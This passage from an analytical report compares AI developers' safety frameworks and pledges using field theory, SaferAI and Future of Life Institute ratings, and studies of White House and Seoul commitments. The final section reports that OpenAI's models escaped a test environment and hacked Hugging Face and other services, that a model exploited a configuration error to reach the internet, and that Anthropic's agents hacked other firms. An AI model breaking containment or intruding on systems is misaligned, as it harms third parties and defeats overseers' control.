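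The publishers' choices of books matched these divisions. Nine of the 19 smallest firms translated nothing from English, while the nine firms that translated only from English were all among the other 37. Money explains much of this, because small publishers could not afford the rights to well-known American authors. They looked instead for good writers nobody else had noticed, in languages such as Catalan, Korean and Hungarian. "We are virtuous by obligation," one of them told the interviewers. At the commercial end, Pierre Belfond bid a million and one dollars in 1988 for the French rights to an unwritten sequel to *Gone with the Wind*.

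Bourdieu thought the best evidence of homology was that as a publisher's literary prestige grew, commercial aims almost always began to weigh more in its decisions. He saw this in Gallimard, which had begun competing for best-sellers to keep its place at the top. Éditions de Minuit was the main exception. It had published Samuel Beckett and Claude Simon, both later Nobel laureates, and had as much prestige as far larger firms, but it still had only 11 employees, did no advertising and refused to bid for foreign best-sellers.

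In the AI equivalent, small developers might hold most firmly to the ideals that everyone in the field professes, partly because they could not outspend larger rivals anyway, and then relax as they became rich. This is quite different from the simple claim that stronger firms promise more. Anthropic's weakening of its pause promise fits this pattern of relaxing with wealth, but the pattern does less to explain similar changes at rivals on different paths.

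Minuit also shows that a publisher's position does not determine its policy. Bourdieu explained such cases by dispositions, the lasting habits of judgement people acquire from upbringing, education and career. He wanted to include publishers' social origins and schooling in the analysis, but the trade was too secretive for him to collect this information systematically.

### Incumbents and challengers

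The sociologists Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam proposed a related theory in *A Theory of Fields* (2012). In a "strategic action field", as they call it, incumbents have the most influence and the rules tend to favor them. Challengers have less influence and usually conform while they wait for a chance to change things. Many fields also contain governance units, such as trade associations, which maintain the rules and generally help incumbents keep their position.

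Incumbents and challengers resemble the dominant and dominated participants in Bourdieu's fields, but his second axis has no clear equivalent in Fligstein and McAdam's theory. A rich subsidiary with little prestige and a prestigious independent with little money publish very different books, yet both are hard to classify as incumbent or challenger. Fligstein and McAdam pay more attention than Bourdieu does to cooperation, especially how skilled organisers build coalitions, and to shocks from neighbouring fields and the state. Their theory is therefore better suited to explaining how firms come to agree on common rules.

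The Frontier Model Forum looks like a governance unit founded by incumbents. If it works like one, its members should defend the common form of a safety framework, while challengers should mostly adopt that form in quiet times and attack it when a crisis makes change possible. Bourdieu's approach would also look for differences among the members, since Amazon and Anthropic have very different mixes of capital.

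### Objections to field analysis

The most damaging objection to the publishers study is circularity. Three of the sixteen variables that Bourdieu used to map positions concern foreign literature, and he then presented translation policy as a leading example of how position shapes strategy. His choice of variables therefore partly guaranteed the match. The third axis largely describes translation policy, so it cannot also be independent evidence that policy follows position. Best-seller rankings raise a milder version of the problem, because a publisher gets onto the lists partly by choosing commercial books.

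Bourdieu planned to check separately whether the pattern of books matched the pattern of publishers. His team started to collect information on 537 translated texts by 510 authors, including genre, original language, price and critical reception, but he abandoned the check because it required too much research. He described the published map as a provisional first reading, and the full analysis never appeared. The study is therefore much better evidence about the structure of French publishing than about homology.

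Researchers should not use the same fact to measure both a firm's position and its position-takings. Bourdieu and Wacquant treat finding a field's limits and finding out which kinds of capital count in it as a single task. That is reasonable, because nobody can know which resources matter in a field before studying it, but it does not justify counting a fact on both sides of a comparison. Researchers can avoid this by mapping positions alone and then adding position-takings as supplementary answers, or by drawing two separate maps and checking whether the same firms are neighbours on both. Some facts will still be hard to assign to one side. For example, an AI developer's reputation for safety looks like symbolic capital, but the firm may have earned it by publishing a strict framework, which is a position-taking.

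Howard Becker, an American sociologist who studied how artists work together, objected that Bourdieu left out people. In a *New Yorker* interview quoted in Carrigan's *Howard Becker and Margaret Archer share a critique of Bourdieu*, he compared a field to a box of little things that "zing around", with forces but nobody doing anything. Becker preferred to speak of a "world", in which people try to get things done by persuading others to help. They may end up with a result that everyone can accept, even though nobody wanted it.

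Bourdieu deliberately left interaction out of his definition of a field. He thought that a small publisher's options depended on Gallimard's resources even if the two never dealt with each other. The publishers study still contains a good deal of interaction. The interviews describe how editors exchange tips about foreign books, and one variable records whether a publisher had a prize juror among its authors. But the map cannot show who talked to whom, which is a serious gap when studying AI developers. Two firms may have similar frameworks because an employee moved from one to the other or because their staff met at the Frontier Model Forum. A researcher could record such contacts separately and check whether firms with few contacts still have similar texts when their positions are similar.

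Better theory cannot fix the problem of small numbers. Bourdieu had 56 firms in his main analysis, and there are far fewer AI developers, so a single firm's decision could change the conclusion. Suppose that four firms in a field of twelve are large and that exactly four make a certain promise. If the promise had nothing to do with size, the four that made it would be the four large ones only once in 495 times, so a perfect match would be strong evidence of a link. But if one of the four were a small firm, the chance of a match at least that good would be 33 in 495, or nearly 7%, which most researchers would not find convincing.

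Defenders of field analysis reply that ordinary significance tests matter less because Bourdieu was describing a whole field, not a sample from a larger one. If the twelve firms are the entire field, they are right that the map describes it accurately, whether or not it would apply elsewhere. But an axis may reflect one unusual firm, which could make the field look more ordered than it is. Redrawing the map with each firm removed in turn would show whether this has happened.

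Even a clear and stable match would not show that position causes position-taking. In the publishers study, a literary agent said that small publishers could not afford best-sellers and probably did not want them anyway, which suggests another explanation. People who love difficult books may start small firms and publish difficult books, in which case their taste explains both the position and the policy. Similarly, founders who worry about AI risk might choose a cautious business model and write a strict framework. Bourdieu would reply that people's dispositions usually fit the positions they take up, so separating the two is artificial. But the distinction matters to anyone who wants to know whether the founders' commitments will last if the company's fortunes change.

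Changes over time are more informative than a single map. After Hachette bought the small publishers Losfeld and Salvy, it kept their names but dropped their founders, and their editorial policies disappeared too. The change of position clearly came first, but the new policies may have resulted more from the founders' departure than from the firms' new place in the field. Separating the two explanations would require a takeover in which the founders stayed.

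## Ratings of written safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores the text of safety frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute grades companies on a much wider range of evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second in both rankings. The order of the other companies depends on who rates them and what the rater counts.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve frameworks that METR compared. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a developer looks for dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and checks that they work, and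 risk governance covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% if it covers it partially and 50% if it covers it moderately but with important gaps. The higher marks are 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider", so the scores partly reflect the difference between hard and soft statements that mattered in the pollution studies.

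On external audits, for example, G42 scored 90% for promising annual outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% because it promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it said only that it might involve outside experts. This criterion is worth 2.5% of the total, so the 80-point gap between G42 and Google DeepMind contributes two points to the difference between their overall scores.

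One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions, and another gave those for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic's score in the table is for the policy it adopted in May 2025, before the February 2026 rewrite removed its promise to pause unilaterally. SaferAI published ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported, and the Future of Life Institute notes a further update in July 2026. The study behind the table was published between those two dates, so the table is not a current ranking.

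| Developer | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic* | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI* | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta* | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind* | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
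| xAI* | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

*An asterisk marks the five developers that Stelling and colleagues considered the most capable.*

The scores are low partly because they compare the frameworks with practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. For a comparison with market position, the differences between firms' scores matter more than the overall level.

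Some of those differences are too small to mean much. One of the two most heavily weighted criteria is whether a framework covers the main known risks. Moving up one step on it, from 25% to 50%, adds 1.25 points to the overall score, which is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI or between Meta and Google DeepMind. Grouping the scores into three bands is safer, with two leaders above 30%, seven firms between 16% and 24%, and three at 11% or below.

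### Capability, company value and the scores

The five most capable developers average 25% overall and the other seven average 15%, so more capable firms tend to have higher-scoring frameworks. Most of this difference comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. The remaining three of the top five average 19%, which is below G42's score and only slightly above those of Microsoft and Amazon.

The link with capability is much clearer in some dimensions than in others. On both risk identification and risk analysis, the five most capable developers all score higher than the other seven. On governance, however, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI score below the median, while G42, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon score above it. On risk treatment, xAI scores lowest of the twelve, partly because its framework gives no detail about its security measures.

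The criteria may explain some of the pattern in risk identification. Frameworks score higher if they cover cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and AI systems that do AI research, the dangers that concern developers of the most powerful models. Cohere left out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI, arguing that research on whether these would cause real harm was immature. It scored 10% for this explanation but 75%, the highest mark of any firm, for how it ranks risks by likelihood and severity. A grader who found Cohere's argument convincing would have scored it higher, and the link between capability and commitment would look a little weaker.

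Comparing scores with company value, rather than capability, gives almost the opposite result. Eight of the scored developers had a known value in late 2026. The five most valuable, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and xAI (counted as part of SpaceX), scored between 16% and 20%. The other three, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored between 21% and 34%. These values are more recent than the frameworks, but earlier values would probably not strengthen the claim that richer firms promise more, since Anthropic was worth far less then.

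### Different firms lead on different promises

Stelling and colleagues also used the usual weights to calculate what a framework would score if it matched the best of the twelve firms on each of the 65 criteria. This score, which they call the "peer ceiling", is 54%, three times the median.

OpenAI and Anthropic received similar average scores for oversight of management, but for different arrangements. OpenAI scored 90% for a board committee that oversees safety decisions and 0% for oversight from outside the board. Anthropic scored 25% for its board's role and 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that receives the company's safety reports. The two criteria have equal weight, so OpenAI averages 45% and Anthropic 50%. A company with both OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust would average about 83%.

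Anthropic's overall score is 20 points below the peer ceiling, which suggests that the firms have different strengths. But the ceiling probably exaggerates these differences, because taking the highest of twelve scores tends to pick out any that the graders set too generously, and including more firms can only raise the ceiling.

The five most capable firms have the highest score to themselves on 29 of the 65 criteria and share it with other firms on 17. The seven other firms lead on 16, and no firm scores anything on the remaining three. Those 16 criteria are not strong evidence against a link with capability. If capability made no difference, the seven firms should lead more often than the five, because there are more of them. On three of the 16, the highest score is only 10%, which means the leading firm barely mentions the subject.

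Eight of the 16 subjects on which the less capable firms lead are in governance. Microsoft names senior executives responsible for particular risks, Nvidia promises regular safety drills and G42 has a management committee for AI risk. Amazon leads on security measures, which fill nearly three pages of its framework and include an encryption service from its own cloud business. Together, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon hold ten of the 16 leads outright. These large, established companies seem to be writing down what they already do well, which fits the idea that firms in different positions make different kinds of promise. A few examples are not enough to establish that, since Microsoft and Amazon still score well below Anthropic and OpenAI on governance as a whole.

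Stelling and colleagues offer two explanations for the 16 leads. The most capable developers might be able to learn from other firms, whose provisions show what is possible. Alternatively, less capable firms might find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability is easy to make if the company's models are nowhere near that level.

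The scores for promises to halt development do not fit the second explanation well. Less capable firms should find these promises easiest to make, yet none of the seven scores above 25% for them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all score 50%, the highest mark any firm received. The second explanation might still account for promises about committees and audits.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the results on governance may be mixed because managing advanced AI requires different practices from ordinary corporate governance, or because companies have not applied their existing experience to their frameworks. They also suggest that firms with less capable models may face less outside pressure to publish detailed plans. The study therefore uses low pressure to explain both why less capable firms might promise more, since they face less pressure to keep their promises, and why they might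 publish less, since they face less pressure to make promises. A theory that includes both kinds of pressure can explain almost any result. To test it, a researcher would have to measure each kind separately, for example by counting regulators' inquiries to each firm.

G42's high position needs particular caution because SaferAI, the rating organisation, helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses in a footnote. The scores may still be fair, but a framework written with the rater's help is likely to fit the rater's criteria well. Leaving G42 out would lower the average of the less capable firms from 15% to 13.5% and reduce their leads from 16 to 13. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would still be below the median on governance.

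### The AI Safety Index

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, published in November 2024, covered six companies. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

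The Future of Life Institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each on the domains closest to their own field. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. On its scale, an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

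The table shows the companies' results in the three editions from July 2025 to July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 report lists OpenAI's overall grade as C+ in one place and C in another, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 is the better figure to use.

| Developer | Overall score, July 2025 | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Safety frameworks grade, July 2025 | Safety frameworks grade, December 2025 | Safety frameworks grade, July 2026 |
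|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | – | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
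| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | – | – | F |

*A dash means that the edition did not cover the company.*

The overall score is a poor measure of commitments because much of it covers other things, such as models' results on safety tests, serious incidents and military use in the current harms domain. The safety frameworks grade also reflects more than frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework, but each got a D- because reviewers gave some credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, got a D, only one step higher.

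Changes in rank can also be misleading. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's score improved, but it would have come fourth anyway because Z.ai's and xAI's scores both fell. xAI's grades fell most in information sharing, from C to D, and in governance, from D to F. xAI also did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies answered in the previous round. Returning the survey is one of the information-sharing indicators, so part of xAI's fall may reflect less cooperation with the institute rather than weaker promises.

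Anthropic's overall score hardly changed over the year in which it overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue, while OpenAI's rose from 2.10 to 2.28. The scores therefore do not seem to follow revenue closely.

Although Anthropic's overall score stayed steady, its grade for information sharing fell from A- to B+ and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C to B-. The rise is surprising because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally before the final edition came out. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the reviewers still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies', with defined thresholds, levels of risk and outside reviews. A company can therefore improve its grade by adding detail while withdrawing one of its most demanding promises.

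### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study (21% to 20%) but much lower in the Future of Life Institute's index (1.32 to 2.01). On AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, Meta scored 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, according to Stelling and colleagues.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each rating organisation uses. SaferAI scores only what is in the framework, while the other ratings also count model cards and published safety research, which help Google DeepMind. Meta's framework describes scenarios in which a model could help cause a catastrophe and the steps leading to it, so it scored 41% on risk modelling against Google DeepMind's 13%. Meta also scored 63% for its plans to look for new kinds of risk after release, against 10% for Google DeepMind, whose framework relies more on phrases such as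 "may be updated if deemed necessary".

This explains the overall scores well, but Google DeepMind is also one step ahead of Meta in the index's safety frameworks domain, where the reviewers worked from SaferAI's own indicators. The reviewers could decide how to weight the indicators, which probably accounts for some of this. They praised Google DeepMind for linking its models' capabilities to security levels developed by RAND, an American research organisation. They also praised Meta's risk modelling, but thought its framework was inadequate on chemical and biological dangers. Companies also revised their frameworks between the two assessments.

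Judged only on the text of their frameworks, the two companies are nearly tied, and which ranks higher depends on fine judgements. Google DeepMind has a large lead only when graders include what it does and publishes outside its framework. A study of written commitments should therefore treat the two as tied, though there would be good reason to place Google DeepMind higher in a study of safety practice.

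### How far the ratings can answer the question

Each organisation's choice of companies limits what its ratings can show about market position. SaferAI scored only developers that had published a framework, so its study leaves out those that made no commitments. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, using the public leaderboard Arena, so its index includes few weak competitors. A link between capability and commitment could be strong among all developers but hard to see in a group made up mostly of leaders.

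The index's exceptions to this rule also make its lowest scores hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek although the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. DeepSeek and Mistral, the only European company, have the two lowest scores. They might score badly because their models are less capable, or because Chinese and European companies face different expectations than American companies do. In China, binding rules and official standards cover much of what voluntary promises cover in the United States. The institute gave its reviewers an explanation of the Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer, but a company that relies on such rules will still have fewer promises to grade.

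The two ratings also confirm each other less than they seem to. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both, and the two overall rankings put them in the same order except for Meta and Google DeepMind. However, the index's safety frameworks section uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence SaferAI supplied. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers did the grading themselves. Their agreement with SaferAI therefore gives some reassurance about its judgement, but not about its choice of what to measure, because anything the indicators miss would affect both ratings.

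Neither rating shows whether companies keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that their method would score a firm too low if it had strong internal practices but little documentation, and too high if it wrote good promises and ignored them. Their criteria also give a company credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is strict enough to be useful. The Future of Life Institute looks at a wider range of evidence, but it has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

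Knowing which company wrote each policy may also have biased the graders. Neither organisation says it hid the companies' names from them. A grader who thinks Anthropic is careful may read a vague sentence in its policy more generously than the same sentence in xAI's. The scores would then partly measure reputation, which Bourdieu would count as part of a firm's position, and they could match market position even if the policies were equally good.

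Outsiders can check SaferAI's scores more easily than those in the Future of Life Institute's index. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so another team could remove the company names from the quotations and grade them again. Some quotations would be hard to disguise, since only Anthropic has a "Responsible Scaling Officer", but most contain no such clue. The Future of Life Institute keeps its seven reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the reviewers disagreed.

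## Who signs public pledges and who keeps them

Reading a company's safety framework cannot show whether the company follows it. Pledges to governments are easier to check, because many companies sign the same text and researchers can look for evidence that each promise was kept. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for the pledge that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. They found much more evidence of kept promises for members of the Frontier Model Forum than for the other signatories, but this difference is weaker evidence about market position than it first appears.

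### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models by attacking them as a hostile user would (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

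The July text applied only to models more powerful than anything the industry had released. A company well behind the leaders could sign it without having to do anything until it caught up. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one, which gave weaker developers obligations too.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company earned a mark if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

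The two scorers agreed at first on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement could be chance, because two people who each ticked half the boxes at random would agree about 50% of the time. The scorers initially disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 marks, so a gap of one or two marks between companies means little.

| Company | Signed | Forum member at the end of 2024 | Marks out of 30 | Score | Score without the four watermarking indicators |
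|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | yes | 25 | 83.3% | 81% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | yes | 24 | 80.0% | 77% |
| Google | July 2023 | yes | 23 | 76.7% | 73% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | yes | 22 | 73.3% | 69% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | yes | 20 | 66.7% | 62% |
| Meta | July 2023 | yes | 20 | 66.7% | 62% |
| IBM | September 2023 | no | 16 | 53.3% | 46% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | no | 15 | 50.0% | 42% |
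| Salesforce | September 2023 | no | 15 | 50.0% | 42% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | no | 14 | 46.7% | 38% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | no | 13 | 43.3% | 35% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | no | 12 | 40.0% | 31% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | no | 11 | 36.7% | 27% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | no | 11 | 36.7% | 27% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | no | 11 | 36.7% | 31% |
| Apple | July 2024 | no | 4 | 13.3% | 15% |

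These scores come from the study's table of individual marks, which its text sometimes contradicts. In the text, for example, Anthropic and Microsoft tie with OpenAI at 83.3%, and Palantir scores 36.7%. The discrepancy matters most for the security of model weights. According to the introduction, companies averaged 17% on this commitment and eleven, including Palantir, scored zero. The table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 22.9%. In either case, most signatories had published nothing showing how they protect their models from theft.

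### Why Forum members scored higher

The six Forum members took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories also did better than the September 2023 signatories, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. The two findings are almost the same, because the July group consisted of the six founding or future Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection, which did not join the Forum, scored below the September average. Its score gives no sign that signing early made a difference by itself, though one company is too few to settle the question.

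The gap between Forum members and the other companies was widest where a company has to let others look for its mistakes. Forum members earned 75% of the available marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, while the other companies earned 10%. For red-teaming, the figures were 67% and 17%. The two groups were closer on public reporting, at 81% and 54%, partly because all sixteen companies described what their models could do. A company would want to publish that anyway because it helps sell the product.

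Some marks required no action. Companies whose main models produce neither sound nor images, such as Anthropic, Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, automatically received all four marks for watermarking. Apple, whose models produce images, received none because it had only said it intended to label them. This rule accounts for four of the eleven marks that separate Apple from Nvidia.

Forum membership also earned two marks directly, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators and the four on watermarking, members average 68% and the others 35%. The gap barely changes, so these flaws in the scoring do not explain it.

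Forum membership is a poor measure of market position because joining is partly a decision to take part in safety work, and a company that joins probably already has staff who do and write about such work. Four of the six members founded the Forum in the same month that they signed the White House pledge. The Forum also publishes material that makes compliance easier, including a 2024 analysis of what safety frameworks contain, which Stelling and colleagues cite. A high score among members could therefore reflect interest in safety, help from the Forum or a strong market position, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

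### What Apple and Nvidia show about company size

A company's market value is a poor predictor of its score. Apple and Nvidia were two of the world's three most valuable companies at the end of 2024, but Apple came last and Nvidia scored well below Anthropic, which was then worth around $20 billion. The two start-ups in the Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic, also scored higher on average than its four large companies.

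Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the scoring period, which may partly explain its result. But the study also found much activity at Apple that did not qualify. The company described red-teaming its models without saying which risks it tested for, and it paid outsiders to find flaws in the computer system that runs its AI features but not in the models themselves.

Nvidia scored 86% on public reporting, more than OpenAI's 71%, and had an internal red team, but it scored zero on the security of model weights and on rewards for reporting flaws. It sells security services to other companies but did not clearly state that it used them to protect its own models.

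Model capability fits the results better than value does, since OpenAI and Anthropic came first and second. Here too, the scoring favors them somewhat. Only they earned the mark for sharing information with government, because both had agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute examine their models. A government tester has good reason to approach the developers of the strongest models first, so this mark may partly reflect market position.

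The large established companies did better on promises to address society's problems and teach people about AI. Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce each earned two of the three marks in this area. Microsoft, for example, had a philanthropic health programme and a scheme to train workers and students. Anthropic earned none of these marks, although it had full marks for red-teaming, information sharing, public reporting and rewards for finding flaws. OpenAI did well on both kinds of promise. These differences, which are hidden in a single total score, are a small piece of evidence that companies with different resources keep different promises.

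### Missing evidence and broken promises

A company can score low without having broken its word. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason to say little about security. A company that guarded its model weights carefully but said nothing about it would score zero. The study's scores therefore don't show whether a company failed to act on its commitments (decoupling) or acted on them without disclosing it.

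High scores can also overstate how well a company keeps its pledges, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even where the same company did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, received the mark for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse.

Companies' own accounts are a poor substitute for independent assessment. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing details of its models, but the researchers counted this as public reporting instead. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for finding security flaws but did not say that these rewards covered its AI systems. Anthropic made checking easier with a page that lists each commitment beside the action it has taken, though outsiders still have to judge whether the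 action is enough.

An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern. In 2024 the magazine asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. It found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing and reports from outsiders. Because the check relied on the companies' own accounts, it supports the general pattern more than any particular score.

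### Who published a framework after Seoul

The promise sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024, to publish a safety framework, is much simpler to check. Ten of them appeared in METR's December 2025 count of published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The six that did not appear were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

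Z.ai and Mistral had still not published a full framework by July 2026. For the remaining four, the December 2025 count is the latest evidence, and any of them could have published one since.

All six Forum members kept the promise to publish a safety framework, compared with four of the ten other signatories. Ten publishers chosen at random from the 16 signatories would include all six members only about 2.6% of the time. But keeping the promise took less work for some companies than for others. Anthropic had published its framework eight months before Seoul, so it didn't need to write anything new.

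Size again explains little. IBM and Samsung are far larger than Cohere, but of the three, only Cohere published a framework. A company's record on one pledge also doesn't reliably predict its record on another, as IBM scored ten points higher than Cohere on the White House commitments. Publishing a framework is a low standard, since Cohere and Naver met it with the two frameworks that SaferAI's researchers scored lowest.

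### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration announced a pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

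Capability predicts who signed this pledge quite well. All five American companies on the Future of Life Institute's list of leading developers signed. Of the three other large American developers, Nvidia signed and Microsoft and Amazon did not. Company value is a poor predictor, since Microsoft and Amazon are each worth far more than Anthropic or OpenAI, which both signed. Forum membership is also a poor predictor, because two members did not sign and two non-members, xAI and Nvidia, did.

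It is hard to tell why a company attended without signing. It may have objected to the terms, or the White House may never have asked it to sign. The accord concerns companies that develop and deploy the most advanced models, so it may have fit some guests more clearly than others.

The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended break-ins to other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator should assess both the monitoring and the internal checks. An independent committee of the board should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

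The accord is better designed in some respects than the 2023 pledge. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them and let the public verify compliance. The accord names specific bodies that a company must have and is aimed at developers of advanced models rather than a broad mix of technology firms. Verification is still its weak point. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company could satisfy a different standard. The accord also has no legal force, unlike the European code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with a law.

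Signing therefore required little, and the list of signatories is weak evidence of what any of the six would give up for safety. Decisions to stop training are more informative, because a developer loses time by stopping.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In response, OpenAI halted some research uses of its most advanced models, including runs in which they could execute code. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, of the latest models it intended to release.

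Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the two-week pause in August covered only some aspects of training and that smaller-scale training continued. But OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer because it wanted more evidence that its safeguards worked and that the model would behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

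OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the pause fits what the company had promised in writing. But a company whose models have just broken into other firms' systems has strong reasons to stop even without a promise. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, which makes the written rule an even less certain explanation for the pause.

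A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It covered the training of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord during this pause.

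Over the two pauses, OpenAI went a total of about three and a half weeks without training at least some of its newest models. The company wrote in August that its stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer has an interest in making its precautions sound burdensome, but losing weeks is a real disadvantage when rivals may still be training.

One of the market's leaders therefore made sacrifices to take these precautions, but this does not show that leaders are more willing than challengers to do so. Only a developer with very capable models has to worry that they will break into other companies' computers, and a weaker rival would have had no comparable training to stop. Anthropic, the other clear leader, has also disclosed that its AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. Announced pauses are also an incomplete record, because a company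 can delay a training run without telling anyone.

The pauses are hard to reconcile with the race model's prediction that developers take few precautions when competition is close and capabilities are public. OpenAI stopped training even though Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue only months earlier. But the model doesn't include pressure from customers, courts or regulators, which could have made continuing worse than stopping after the attack on Hugging Face.

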